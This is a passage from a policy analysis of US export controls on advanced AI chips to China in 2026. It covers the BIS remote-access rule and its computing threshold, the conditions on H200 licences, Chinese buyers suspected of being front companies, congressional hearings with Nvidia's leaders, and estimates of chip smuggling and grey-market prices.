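BIS made one exception, for commercial recommender systems, the programs that online shops and social media use to choose which products or posts to show. The system must do nothing else, and the supplier must report the arrangement. A system that generates text or images does not qualify. Katten found that this exception contradicts another part of the rule's introduction, where BIS suggests that operators serving recommender systems can continue for only 90 days without a licence.

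It is unclear whether BIS has the power to do all this. The 2018 export control law covers items, but the new section comes close to regulating a service. BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would have extended the law to cloud access, but Congress has not done so. WilmerHale sees this as a weakness in BIS's position. BIS can reply that it is still controlling chips by limiting what their owners may do with them, much as the military end-user rule does. A company that is refused a licence or penalised may ask a court to decide.

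### How much computing is 12 million TPP?

Before rounding, the H200's TPP is 15,832. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives 757.96, so the 758th chip crosses the limit. H200s usually come eight to a server, so the practical limit is 94 servers. The table applies the same arithmetic to smaller and larger rentals.

| Rental | Total TPP | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| One server with eight H200s | 126,656 | 1.1% |
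| Northwestern Polytechnical's five contracts of 2026, combined | At least 453,000 | 3.8% |
| 94 servers with eight H200s | 11,905,664 | 99.2% |
| 95 servers with eight H200s | 12,032,320 | 100.3% |

The threshold is low for cloud companies but very high for a university department. WilmerHale notes that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice the threshold amount without a licence as a low-volume order. The cybersecurity school at Northwestern Polytechnical rented two servers, and it would have had to rent 95 at once to reach the threshold.

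TPP measures speed, so the threshold limits how many chips a customer uses at once but not for how long. A Chinese company could rent 750 H200s for a year and stay just under the threshold. Those roughly 6.6 million chip-hours would cost about 72 million yuan ($10 million) at the rate in the university's January contracts.

**Linked data centres.** BIS adds together facilities whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer over linked sites. Suppose an operator rents a Chinese customer 400 H200s in Johor and 400 in Jakarta. If the sites are linked, their combined 12.7 million TPP exceeds the limit, but if they are not, each site is well within it. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider keeping capacity for Chinese customers separate from the rest.

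A customer can still split its own demand between providers. If it rents 700 chips from one provider and 700 from an unrelated competitor, the two data centres probably do not count as linked, and the providers would not necessarily know about each other.

Suppose instead that one data centre rents 400 H200s to each of two unconnected Chinese companies. Each company rents 6.3 million TPP, about half the limit, but together they exceed it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds the rule unclear on whether to add the two amounts together, and advises operators to measure use across all their customers. Katten recommends tracking each customer group. In its introduction, BIS refers to "companies" in one place and "an entity" in another, which gives some support to both readings.

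If BIS counts customers separately, no university in the published records comes near the threshold. If it adds them together, a provider renting one eight-H200 server to each of 95 Chinese customers would need a licence, and a university could fall within the rule because of who else used the same data centre.

### Ninety days for existing customers

Many data centres were already serving large Chinese customers when the rule took effect. Section 744.24 gives them 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stresses that applying by that date is not enough, so operators depend on BIS to decide in time.

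An operator that misses the deadline will "face future export restrictions", which suggests that it would lose access to new US hardware. An operator whose data centre is already full might risk that for a while, but servers break down and chips age, so few cloud companies can do without new supplies for long. BIS also mentions the Entity List as a possible consequence for foreign companies that evade the rule.

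The provision applies to data centres that provide a "significant volume" of computing but does not define the phrase, although the 12 million TPP threshold is the natural candidate. According to WilmerHale, BIS also does not identify the prohibition that such a licence would lift. The chips were exported lawfully and the customer has not changed, so it is hard to say which transaction now needs permission. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, less than a month before the deadline.

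### The five added countries

BIS returned to controlling chips at the border for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Unless the exemption for US-headquartered recipients applies, a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to these countries or transfer them within one, regardless of the user or quantity. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain pre-approved entities.

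This requirement lets BIS examine small providers that section 744.24 would miss. A Malaysian company that wants a single eight-H200 server must now apply for a licence, and BIS can ask who will rent it. The company could still give a false answer or change its customers later, and the requirement does not cover servers installed before November. A provider in Europe can import the same server without a licence as long as it does not serve large Chinese customers.

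Malaysia may start collecting useful evidence of its own. Its trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA. If an operator declared 100 servers with eight H200 chips each but used only a fifth of the megawatt they need, officials would have reason to question it. Electricity readings would help more with smuggling than with rentals, because they cannot identify the people logging in.

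### Universities, small rentals and providers inside China

Universities probably fall within section 744.24. BIS's summary of the rule refers to "companies" headquartered in China, which would ordinarily exclude a state university, but its more detailed introduction refers to "an entity", which would include one. Jones Day also describes the restricted customers as entities. Excluding defence universities would make little sense given BIS's stated aim of keeping this computing power from supporting military and intelligence activities. A provider's lawyer could still argue for the narrower reading until BIS settles the point.

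Small rentals fall outside the section unless BIS adds customers together, but an older rule may cover some of them. In November BIS stated that the headquarters test, in force since 2023, already applies when a Chinese-headquartered company is the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data centre, which BIS defines as using more than half of the centre's total computing power. The test has no minimum size. The table compares the two rules for a data centre in Europe with one Chinese customer, assuming that the supplier knew of the customer when it shipped the chips.

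| H200s in the data centre | Rented to the Chinese customer | Headquarters test, as BIS reads it | Section 744.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 (100%) | Licence needed | Below the threshold |
| 1,000 | 800 (80%) | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| 2,000 | 800 (40%) | Not covered | Licence needed |
| 2,000 | 8 (0.4%) | Not covered | Below the threshold |

The last row is the usual case for a university. A small provider that bought one server for one Chinese institute would have a problem, but a large cloud company with the same customer would not.

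BIS's reading of the older test, which controlled chips "for an entity" headquartered in China, is disputed. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* objects that BIS never expressly said this included computing delivered as a service, and Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about past data-centre deals contestable. BIS's argument is stronger where a data centre bought chips solely to serve one Chinese company, because those chips were naturally "for" that company, and weaker against an operator that relied on the advice of 2009 and 2014. An operator that follows BIS's advice to report past violations would be accepting an interpretation that a court might reject.

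The wording of section 744.24 covers providers inside China, because BIS applies it to data centres "wherever located". The section adds little for chips recently imported into China, because the remote-access conditions on H200 licences already apply to lawful imports and General Prohibition 10 may apply to smuggled chips.

The main addition concerns chips that are already installed. A Chinese cloud company that lawfully installed 3,000 A100s before October 2022 has about 15 million TPP. It would now need a licence to begin renting all of them to Chinese customers, at least if BIS adds up the computing power those customers rent. If it was already renting them out, the 90-day deadline would apply. Few such companies seem likely to ask Washington for permission to serve customers in their own country, and US investigators have no practical way to check their accounts. The threat of losing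 future supplies is also weak against a company that already cannot easily buy US chips.

### Customers of US clouds

The rules leave a different gap inside the United States. Section 744.24 applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, and a chip sent from a US supplier to a data centre in Virginia is none of these. Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Restricting Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) describes the section as a control on data centres outside the United States. It therefore does not appear to cover a Chinese company that rents the Virginia chips, however many it uses. Separate rules do limit the help US companies can give to foreign military-intelligence bodies.

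In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a partial remedy that would have required US cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and tell the department when one of them trained a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity. The identity checks came from an executive order that President Trump signed in January 2021, and the reporting duty came from one that President Biden signed in October 2023. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which weakened the basis for the reporting duty but not for the identity checks. The department does not appear to have issued a final rule, and it is unclear whether it still intends to.

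Identity checks would catch a listed university that opened an account in its own name. They would be less effective against the kind of supplier that appears in Northwestern Polytechnical's records, a little-known technology company that could open the account itself, pass every check and give its client the password. To prevent this, a cloud provider would have to ask who else uses the account and watch for signs that the answer was false, such as a small trading company suddenly running aerodynamic simulations. That would mean monitoring customers' work, which many, including innocent ones, would resent.

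## How Washington vetted Chinese buyers of the H200

In the cases described so far, private sellers did most of the screening, often relying on little more than a signed statement and a company website. When H200s go to China under licence, US officials review the buyers, using intelligence that distributors don't see. The licences that BIS granted in 2026 are therefore a test of screening under unusually good conditions.

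### What the January rule requires

President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. BIS set the terms in its rule of 15 January 2026, which also covers comparable chips such as the MI325X from Nvidia's US rival AMD. The limits on computing power and memory bandwidth decide only which chips qualify. To have an application reviewed case by case, the exporter must also certify that:

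- the exports will not delay US customers' orders or take factory capacity away from them;
- the chips sent to China add up to no more than half the computing power of the same product shipped for use in the United States;
- the chips are not for military, military-intelligence, nuclear, missile, or chemical or biological weapons use;
- no party to the sale falls under the Entity List or certain Treasury sanctions, and neither these parties nor military users will get remote access to the chips;
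- it has told BIS how the buyer screens its own customers and secures its premises;
- an independent US laboratory will test every shipment before it leaves the country.

An exporter that has not yet completed the certification can promise to submit it before shipping, so BIS may review an application before it has all the evidence. The rule does not exclude companies on the Pentagon's 1260H list.

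Case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS still presumes that it will refuse licences to ship chips from another country, resell them inside China, or supply a Chinese company's data centre abroad. Tencent therefore had a better chance of getting H200s for a site in Shenzhen than for one in Singapore.

If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must give BIS a list of the intended remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. The buyer must not pass the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone the licence does not name, unless BIS agrees. It must also keep listed and military organisations from using those models remotely. These conditions address the indirect route that McFaul and Bresnick described, in which the PLA buys systems built on civilian companies' models. However, they apply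 only to buyers that rent out the chips, so they don't cover a company that trains models on its own chips and rents none out. A cloud company that published its weights for anyone to download would seem to break the condition on weights, but the rule does not mention open publication.

### Which conditions officials can check

The conditions on the hardware are much easier to verify than the conditions on the buyer.

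| Condition | Where the evidence comes from | How officials could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip performance | Tests by a US laboratory with no stake in the sale | Directly, before export |
| Limit on the volume sent to China | The exporter's shipment figures | From the exporter's US records |
| No military or listed party | The exporter's confirmation | Against lists, company registers and intelligence |
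| Screening of the buyer's customers | The buyer's description, passed on by the exporter | On paper, or by examining the buyer's accounts in China |
| Named remote users | A list from the buyer or another party to the sale | On paper, or by examining the buyer's accounts in China |
| Physical security | A description of the buyer's site | By a visit that Beijing must agree to |

The laboratory chooses a sample from each batch and confirms that the chips are no more powerful than the application states. This prevents a seller from shipping a faster chip under an H200 licence, but the test provides no information about the customer. BIS says it will routinely confirm the certifications "using any methods it deems appropriate", but it does not name any.

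A list of remote users also works poorly for a cloud company, which keeps adding customers. The company has to screen later customers itself, and it can miss a listed university that uses another company's account.

Lawmakers raised this problem as soon as BIS announced the rule. According to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule*, Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that a ban on military use would be "very, very difficult, if not impossible, to enforce". Gregory Meeks doubted that the administration would choose the right customers. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Mast, worried about Chinese access to Nvidia's chips but pointed to the rule's bar on military users and its controls on remote access.

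### The 25% charge

Trump announced that the US government would receive 25% of the value of the sales. The text of the BIS rule contains no charge, though press reports often describe the payment as a condition of the rule. Covington (2026) notes that a tariff took effect on the same day as the rule, and JD Supra describes the tariff as an action under Section 232, a law that lets the president tax imports on national security grounds.

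H200s assembled in Taiwan would not normally enter the United States on their way to China. The administration requires them to do so in order to collect an import tariff, according to New York Times reporting in The Business Times. The detour also lets the laboratory test the chips and makes the sale an export from the United States, the only kind that qualifies for case-by-case review.

The charge does not help screen buyers, because a front company can pay it as easily as a genuine one. It does give the government income from each sale. Nvidia's H200 sales to China came to $2.4 billion in the three months to October 2026, so the charge would have raised about $600 million if it applied to the full price.

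### Comments from the buyers

Some prospective buyers saw a draft of the conditions, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told House investigators in a closed interview on 2 December 2026, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026). Around the start of the year, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, sent Teter proposed national security conditions for H200 sales. Teter shared them with Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu, combined their edits into one position and, at Kessler's request, presented it on a call with US government agencies.

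In its heading for this episode, the committee claims that "Chinese Military Companies Helped Write" the conditions, which goes further than the testimony it summarises. Tencent was the only one of the four companies already on the 1260H list at the start of 2026, and Teter was unsure whether it had taken part. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether the Commerce Department adopted any of the changes. The committee's summary also does not specify whether the draft was for the January rule or for terms that BIS would attach to individual licences.

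Regulators often ask companies whether a planned requirement is workable, and a cloud provider knows better than an official what it can record about its users. But these companies stood to benefit from lighter checks on themselves, and their comments reached the government through a seller that wanted the sales to go ahead.

### What BIS approved

Licence applications are normally confidential, but on 19 November 2026 Mast used a provision of the Export Control Reform Act to publish data on applications for Nvidia and AMD chips, in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The tables begin in December 2025 and are dated 11 May 2026. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS had approved 879,868, about a quarter.

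EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) and Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026) list the approvals for seven companies, including their subsidiaries:

| Buyer | Nvidia chips | AMD chips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 | 150,000 |
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 | 150,000 |
| Didi | 24,780 | 75,000 | 99,780 |
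| Alibaba | 75,000 | none listed | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | none listed | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | none listed | 43,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 | none listed | 4,000 |

These seven account for about two-thirds of the approved chips. The repeated figure of 75,000 looks like a standard limit. In May, The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* described it as a limit per buyer, but Tencent and ByteDance got twice that number by applying through both suppliers.

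According to Eastland and Ford in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*, BIS cut Alibaba's allocation far below the roughly 950,000 chips requested for it, while Tencent, Baidu and BYD got all the chips they requested. The low overall approval rate is therefore weak evidence of careful vetting. Limiting quantity reduces China's total gain, but a buyer willing to divert chips can still divert them from an order of 75,000.

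Even a small leak from a 75,000-chip order would matter to a university. If an importer lost track of 0.1% of the chips, 75 would be missing, more than the 58 or so that Northwestern Polytechnical is known to have bought or rented in 2026.

Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD are now on the 1260H list, and together they received approval for 272,000 chips. Only Tencent was formally on the list when BIS approved the sales. The Pentagon added the other three in February 2026, withdrew that version, and added them again in the June update, after the date of the tables. Mast's release calls Alibaba a designated military company without noting that it was not formally listed when the sales were approved. Officials who approved a sale after February could have known that the Pentagon was considering the designation, but the January rule did not require them to refuse for that reason.

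### What reached China

Every approved entry in the May tables is marked "Approved, not shipped". Beijing caused much of the delay. Nextgov, citing Reuters, reported that in January Chinese customs officials told agents the H200 could not enter the country, and that the government told technology companies to buy it only when absolutely necessary. The government was trying to promote Chinese chips, according to The Business Times.

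Deliveries began in the summer. Kessler told a congressional committee in July that shipments had started but were very small, and several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, according to Goel, in *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms*. Sales to China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the three months to July and 2.2%, the $2.4 billion mentioned above, in the following quarter.

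Nvidia has not published how many chips that figure covers. At the prices in the Hsu and Lui smuggling cases, which ranged from a little under $23,000 to about $35,000 per chip, $2.4 billion would buy roughly 69,000 to 105,000 chips, or about 8% to 12% of the total that BIS had approved for Nvidia and AMD by May.

On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company had stopped all H200 shipments to China, including those with US approval. This limits the immediate risk from badly chosen buyers, but the chips already in China remain there.

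By the time Northwestern Polytechnical ordered two H200s in October, tens of thousands of licensed H200s had probably arrived in China, so the source of its chips could realistically have been a leak from a licensed importer rather than smuggling.

### Four approved companies

The New York Times looked into some of the less familiar companies that BIS had cleared. It found that about two dozen companies had received approval, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*.

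**New Matrix** was about 17 months old in November 2026. It had clearance to assemble H200s into servers for other customers. When BIS approved it, its registered address was a compound outside Beijing where thousands of companies are registered on paper. It then moved its registration to an industrial park, where a reporter found an unfinished, empty office. The building's directory did not list New Matrix, and the property managers had no record of it. Its website named no staff.

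WireScreen's data link two of New Matrix's main owners to companies connected with Wise Road, a private equity firm on the Entity List since 2024, and with Wise Road's founder, Li Bin. Two analysts who examined the records believed New Matrix may be a front for firms associated with Wise Road. Tom's Hardware calls Li the founder of New Matrix, but the Times article does not.

Paper addresses are common among small Chinese companies and prove little on their own. They are harder to explain for a company that is supposed to build AI servers, because that work needs a workshop, testing equipment and a lot of electricity. New Matrix might use another company's factory, but BIS would then need to know whose. Its thin website and paper address resemble red flags that BIS had published in May 2025.

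**Maginfra** also had approval to assemble servers. In September a Times reporter found a small locked room with some chairs and empty desks at its listed address, and the receptionists had not heard of the company. Maginfra shares staff and patents with Inspur, the server maker on the Entity List, and both have government owners. Analysts believed Maginfra was an offshoot of Inspur.

Despite its empty office, Maginfra has supplied high-performance computers to universities and state-owned companies, according to Chinese contracts cited in The Indian Express' *How a blacklisted Chinese tech giant kept buying America's best AI chips*. The article, another New York Times investigation, also traces technology from Inspur's foreign subsidiaries to a Malaysian manufacturer, which shipped expensive unlabelled servers to Maginfra. The trade records do not show which chips the servers contained.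 BIS gave Maginfra a role in handling licensed chips although the company already sold computers to the kind of institution the conditions are meant to monitor.

Teter confirmed that Chinese companies had asked Nvidia to use Maginfra and New Matrix as facilitators for H200 sales. According to the committee's summary, when investigators asked him about reports that the two might be smuggling fronts, he questioned whether preventing diversion within China mattered. Such diversion matters under the January rule because BIS approves a particular buyer, not whoever that buyer might resell to.

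**Zhejiang Yindun Cloud Technology** had a licence to buy H200s. It works partly from a data centre owned by Range Intelligent Computing Technology Group, a cloud company that has sold services to military contractors. Several Yindun executives are relatives of Range's founder. Range provides cloud computing for a satellite programme run by the defence bureau of Hebei province, and a firm on the Entity List owns part of a Range subsidiary that works on quantum communications. Range therefore has defence customers, but this does not show that Yindun bought the chips for them. The shared building is the more practical concern, because a visitor could not easily tell whose customers were using a given server.

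**Shanghai Jiatang**, which also had a licence to buy H200s, grew out of Datang Telecom, a state-owned chipmaker that supplies the Chinese military. Datang's controlling shareholder, the China Academy of Telecommunications Technology, has developed military cryptography. The Times does not report what Jiatang planned to do with its H200s or whether it still works with Datang.

Jiatang, Yindun and Maginfra did not respond to the newspaper's requests for comment.

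### Whether the Affiliates Rule would have caught them

All four companies needed licences anyway, so the Affiliates Rule would have affected only how their applications were reviewed. Exporters must certify that no party to the sale is subject to Entity List restrictions, and the rule would have extended those restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed parties. An exporter selling to such a company could not have made the certification, and the application would have lost its case-by-case review.

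| Company | Link to a listed party | Result under the 50% test, on the published facts |
|---|---|---|
| New Matrix | Two main owners connected with companies around Wise Road | Not covered, unless listed parties such as Wise Road own at least half through those people or companies |
| Maginfra | Staff and patents shared with Inspur | Unclear; covered only if Inspur or other listed parties own at least half |
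| Zhejiang Yindun | A listed firm owns part of a subsidiary of Range, whose founder's relatives help run Yindun | Not covered |
| Shanghai Jiatang | None reported; it grew out of a military supplier | Not covered, unless listed parties own at least half |

The test depends on ownership percentages, which the Times does not give. Maginfra and Inspur's shared government ownership would not be enough, because the Chinese state as a whole is not a listed party. Family ties and a shared building do not count either. A listed investor in a Range subsidiary does not affect Range itself, let alone Yindun, a separate company run by relatives.

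New Matrix and Maginfra might still have triggered Red Flag 29, but only if Nvidia already knew that a listed party owned part of them.

BIS did not need the Affiliates Rule to refuse any of the four. Under case-by-case review, officials can consider who runs a company, where it operates and whom it supplies, and can refuse if they cannot establish these things. BIS has not published its reasons for approving the companies, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials missed the connections or knew about them and accepted them with conditions.

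### Replies and the December hearings

After Mast released the data, the Commerce Department replied that its approach followed the January rule, which imposes "significant additional national security-related requirements" on applicants. BIS added that it had given Congress details of approved and rejected applications, according to Goel. Nvidia said the process had taken more than half a year and that the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes. AMD said it complies with US export controls and has rigorous processes to ensure this.

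These replies explain what the rule requires, but not what officials did to check a particular buyer. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*, Chris McGuire doubts that Commerce "conducted any serious national security review". The records give only outcomes and quantities, so they cannot show whether he is right, but the Times' findings on New Matrix make his doubt reasonable.

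Congress questioned Nvidia's leaders on three days in a row in early December. Jensen Huang, newly back as chief executive, answered questions in private for nearly 12 hours on 1 December. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026) reports that he was not aware the Chinese military used Nvidia chips and would defer to the US government on military uses. He also said that Teter was responsible for export compliance and customer checks.

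Huang's position exposes a weakness in the licensing system. The January rule makes the exporter confirm that a sale is not for a military user, and BIS relies on that confirmation unless it investigates. If Nvidia relies on the government to identify military users, each can treat the other's approval as proof that the buyer is safe.

Teter's interview the next day raised further doubts about how well Nvidia passes on what it knows. He said he had ordered a block on sales to Megaspeed in October 2025, months later than the June date in earlier accounts. He also indicated that Nvidia may not have told the server makers that sell its products in South-East Asia about the block. Mast said afterwards that the company probably had controls suited to a maker of video-game chips, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). These are lawmakers' accounts of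 closed sessions, and the committees had not yet published the full transcripts.

At the public hearing of the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, Huang said he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that the company had complied with export controls. In her opening statement, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the committee, asked why "our government let him do that", referring to Nvidia's sales (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

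The officials who granted the licences could answer that better than Huang. The Senate committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). Mast's committee had asked Kessler to testify in early December, but by 20 November he had not publicly agreed. Meeks plans more public hearings once Democrats take control of Congress in January (WXXI News, *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security*, 2026).

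## How much screening has achieved

The smuggling cases and Jensen Huang's testimony in December 2026 show that screening does not stop every buyer. It may still have denied chips to some buyers, made them scarcer and more expensive for others, or kept law-abiding companies out of the trade. Smuggling estimates provide evidence about the first effect, Chinese market prices about the second, and the conduct of Nvidia and its customers about the third. Almost all of this evidence concerns the Chinese market as a whole rather than the armed forces specifically.

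### Estimates of smuggled chips

The most detailed estimate so far comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that measures the world's AI computing power. Its median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so an A100 counts as about a third of one and newer Blackwell chips count as more than one. The estimate covers only hardware inside China, so it excludes chips that Chinese customers rent abroad.

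Epoch AI estimated diverted computing power from two directions. Outside China, it listed diversion cases from indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025, which came to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted these because courts have tested few of the allegations and some chips may never have arrived. It then scaled the total up to account for undiscovered cases, assuming that investigators detect about a quarter of diverted computing power. This gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

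Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year. For 2024, it assumed 38 to 150 dealers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips. After adding chips that bypass the dealers, it got a median estimate of 700,000 chips. Its published figure combines this estimate with the one based on diversion cases, which it gives more weight.

The Super Micro scheme, with about 141,000 H100-equivalents, and Megaspeed, with about 111,000, account for nearly nine-tenths of the alleged diversion. A guilty plea supports at least part of the Super Micro figure. The Megaspeed figure comes from comparing the 136,000 or more processors the company had imported by November 2025 with the roughly 86,000 that Nvidia counted at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Huang testified that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling there. Epoch AI therefore lets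 the number of diverted Megaspeed chips range from zero to 50,000.

An earlier study, CNAS (2025), by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Listings that gave the seller's stock averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for cards, which implied roughly 100,000 H100s in all. The study describes these data as patchy and probably unreliable. Its overall estimate for 2024, which also drew on press reports, was 140,000 chips, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, later extended the estimate to 2025.

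| Period | Earlier estimate, in H100-equivalents | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS: 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| 2025 | Zakaria: 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Both years | Zakaria: 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

The estimates overlap, but they are not independent, because Zakaria started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI took its ranges for dealers and sales largely from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged the number of chips a typical dealer sells, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction.

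According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysian customs recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Chinese importers have little reason to hide smuggled servers from Chinese customs, because the trade breaks US law but not Chinese law. The gap of about $3 billion is consistent with large-scale smuggling, but it could also include ordinary servers and goods that passed through a third port, which the two countries may record differently.

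At the median of Epoch AI's estimate, about a third of the AI computing power in China had arrived illegally, and China's total was around 1.9 million H100-equivalents, a little under a tenth of the world's. Chinese companies would very probably own more without US controls, although Beijing has also kept some American chips out. Most of the reduction due to US controls comes from the rules that cover every buyer in China. None of these estimates gives the military's share, so they cannot show how much the Entity List or the military end-user rules have added.

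### Why the known cases give no success rate

The share of attempted illegal purchases that screening has stopped can't be calculated, because neither the number stopped nor the number attempted is known. Distributors seldom announce that they have turned down a suspicious order, and a laboratory that gives up after a few refusals leaves at most a record of a failed tender. Buyers who succeed have strong reasons to hide it.

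US officials kept about two-thirds of Alan Hao Hsu's $160 million of chips from reaching China, and Taiwanese customs stopped 56 of the 130 servers in the Feihu case. These figures can make screening look more effective than it is, because they cover only schemes that investigators discovered. The overall share of chips stopped also depends on how many schemes investigators missed, since they stopped nothing in those.

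Epoch AI had to guess what share of diverted computing power investigators detect. Its main text uses a range of 10% to 80%, although a note in the same report puts the upper limit at 60%. It based the central value partly on detection rates for tax evasion, about 25%, and corporate fraud, about 33%. For every 100 chips in the known cases, a 10% rate implies 1,000 diverted chips in total, and an 80% rate implies 125.

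Detection also often comes too late to stop the shipment. Investigators who catch a repeat smuggler can reconstruct earlier shipments, and those count as detected even though the chips are already in China. A rise in prosecutions could therefore mean either that enforcement has improved or that smuggling has increased.

### Prices in China

Prices are better evidence because dealers in China quote them to reporters fairly openly. The best-documented prices are for a server with eight B300s, Blackwell chips that BIS does not license for China.

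| Date | Price in China | Price in the United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | About 4 million yuan | About $500,000 | 1.1 to 1.2 |
| April 2026 | About 7 million yuan ($1 million) | About $550,000 | 1.8 |
| June 2026 | More than 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) | About $400,000 | 2.8 |
| Early December 2026 | About 22 million yuan ($3 million) | $770,000 to $1.2 million | 2.5 to 4 |

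The figures for late 2025 and April come from Reuters reporting in The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*. The June prices come from the Financial Times, via Thubron's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*, and the latest come from the South China Morning Post, via Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China's Grey Market* (2026). Ferreira's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (2026) reports offers of up to $3.4 million in Shenzhen, which he puts at five to six times the US price. He seems to assume a US price of around $600,000, well below the listings that Freedom Bunker cites.

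The ratio of the Chinese price to the US price is more informative than the Chinese price alone, because demand for AI servers has also raised US prices. The ratio rose from between 1.1 and 1.2 to at least 2.5 in about a year. Reuters' sources attributed the jump in April to strong Chinese demand and to the US crackdown on smuggling, including the prosecution of Super Micro's co-founder the month before. After BIS restricted rentals in November, an unusual number of used B300 systems went on sale outside China. If those machines could cross the border easily, the two prices should have moved closer together.

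Screening does not explain the whole premium. James (2026), in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, reports that servers with five-year-old A100s tripled in price, to as much as $82,000, and links this to a customs freeze as well as the crackdown. Beijing has made some American hardware harder to import, which raises prices just as a US control does.

Scarcity hurts large buyers most. At December prices, a company buying 1,000 B300 servers would pay roughly $2 billion more in China than in the United States. A single server at $3 million would cost nearly twelve times the average AI-related PLA contract of 2023 and 2024. But a military laboratory does not need a B300. A Shenzhen dealer told the South China Morning Post that B300s had "long been out of stock" and that the H200, H100 and A100 were the best chips he could get. Those are the models in the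 university records, and the universities were still buying them in the autumn of 2026.

Besides paying the premium, buyers wait weeks for delivery, and Nvidia refuses to service diverted systems. These problems matter less to a university with one broken server than to a company that depends on thousands.

### Sellers who stay away

Some companies have changed their behaviour. Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s to China and, in late November, told partners to halt server shipments to four South-East Asian countries, according to Freedom Bunker. Many Chinese technology companies avoid putting Nvidia hardware on their own books because they fear US sanctions, Reuters' sources said in April.

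Nvidia's own checks on Megaspeed had an effect, but a late one. Huang told senators that the chips often stayed in boxes for weeks or months before anyone installed them, and that Megaspeed seemed not to want Nvidia to look inside every box, according to AP's *Jensen Huang Faced Bruising Questions Over Affairs, Chip Smuggling* (2026). Nvidia then put the company on its no-sale list. Epoch AI's list of cases includes a broker's $120 million order for 2,400 chips, which was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia, but Epoch AI still counts the chips as diverted.

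Huang denies that Nvidia sold restricted chips to anyone it believed was diverting them. He attributes the diversion to "our customers' customers' customer". The Justice Department has sent Nvidia subpoenas about possible smuggling but does not regard the company as a target, a person familiar with the matter told KIOS.

When established suppliers leave, however, companies with less to lose take over the business. The PLA's growing use of intermediaries, which Costello documented, is partly a result of the controls. Compliance by large sellers slows the trade but does not end it. Buyers pay more and face a greater risk of fraud, and US officials find it harder to see who is buying.

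### Whether the armed forces need American chips

Nvidia disputes that the small quantities in the procurement records have any military importance. Huang has said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of the security risk, and that China does not need them to build its military. In December 2025 he told reporters that restrictions had not slowed China's progress in AI, according to AP's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans as Debate over Intensifying AI Race* (2025).

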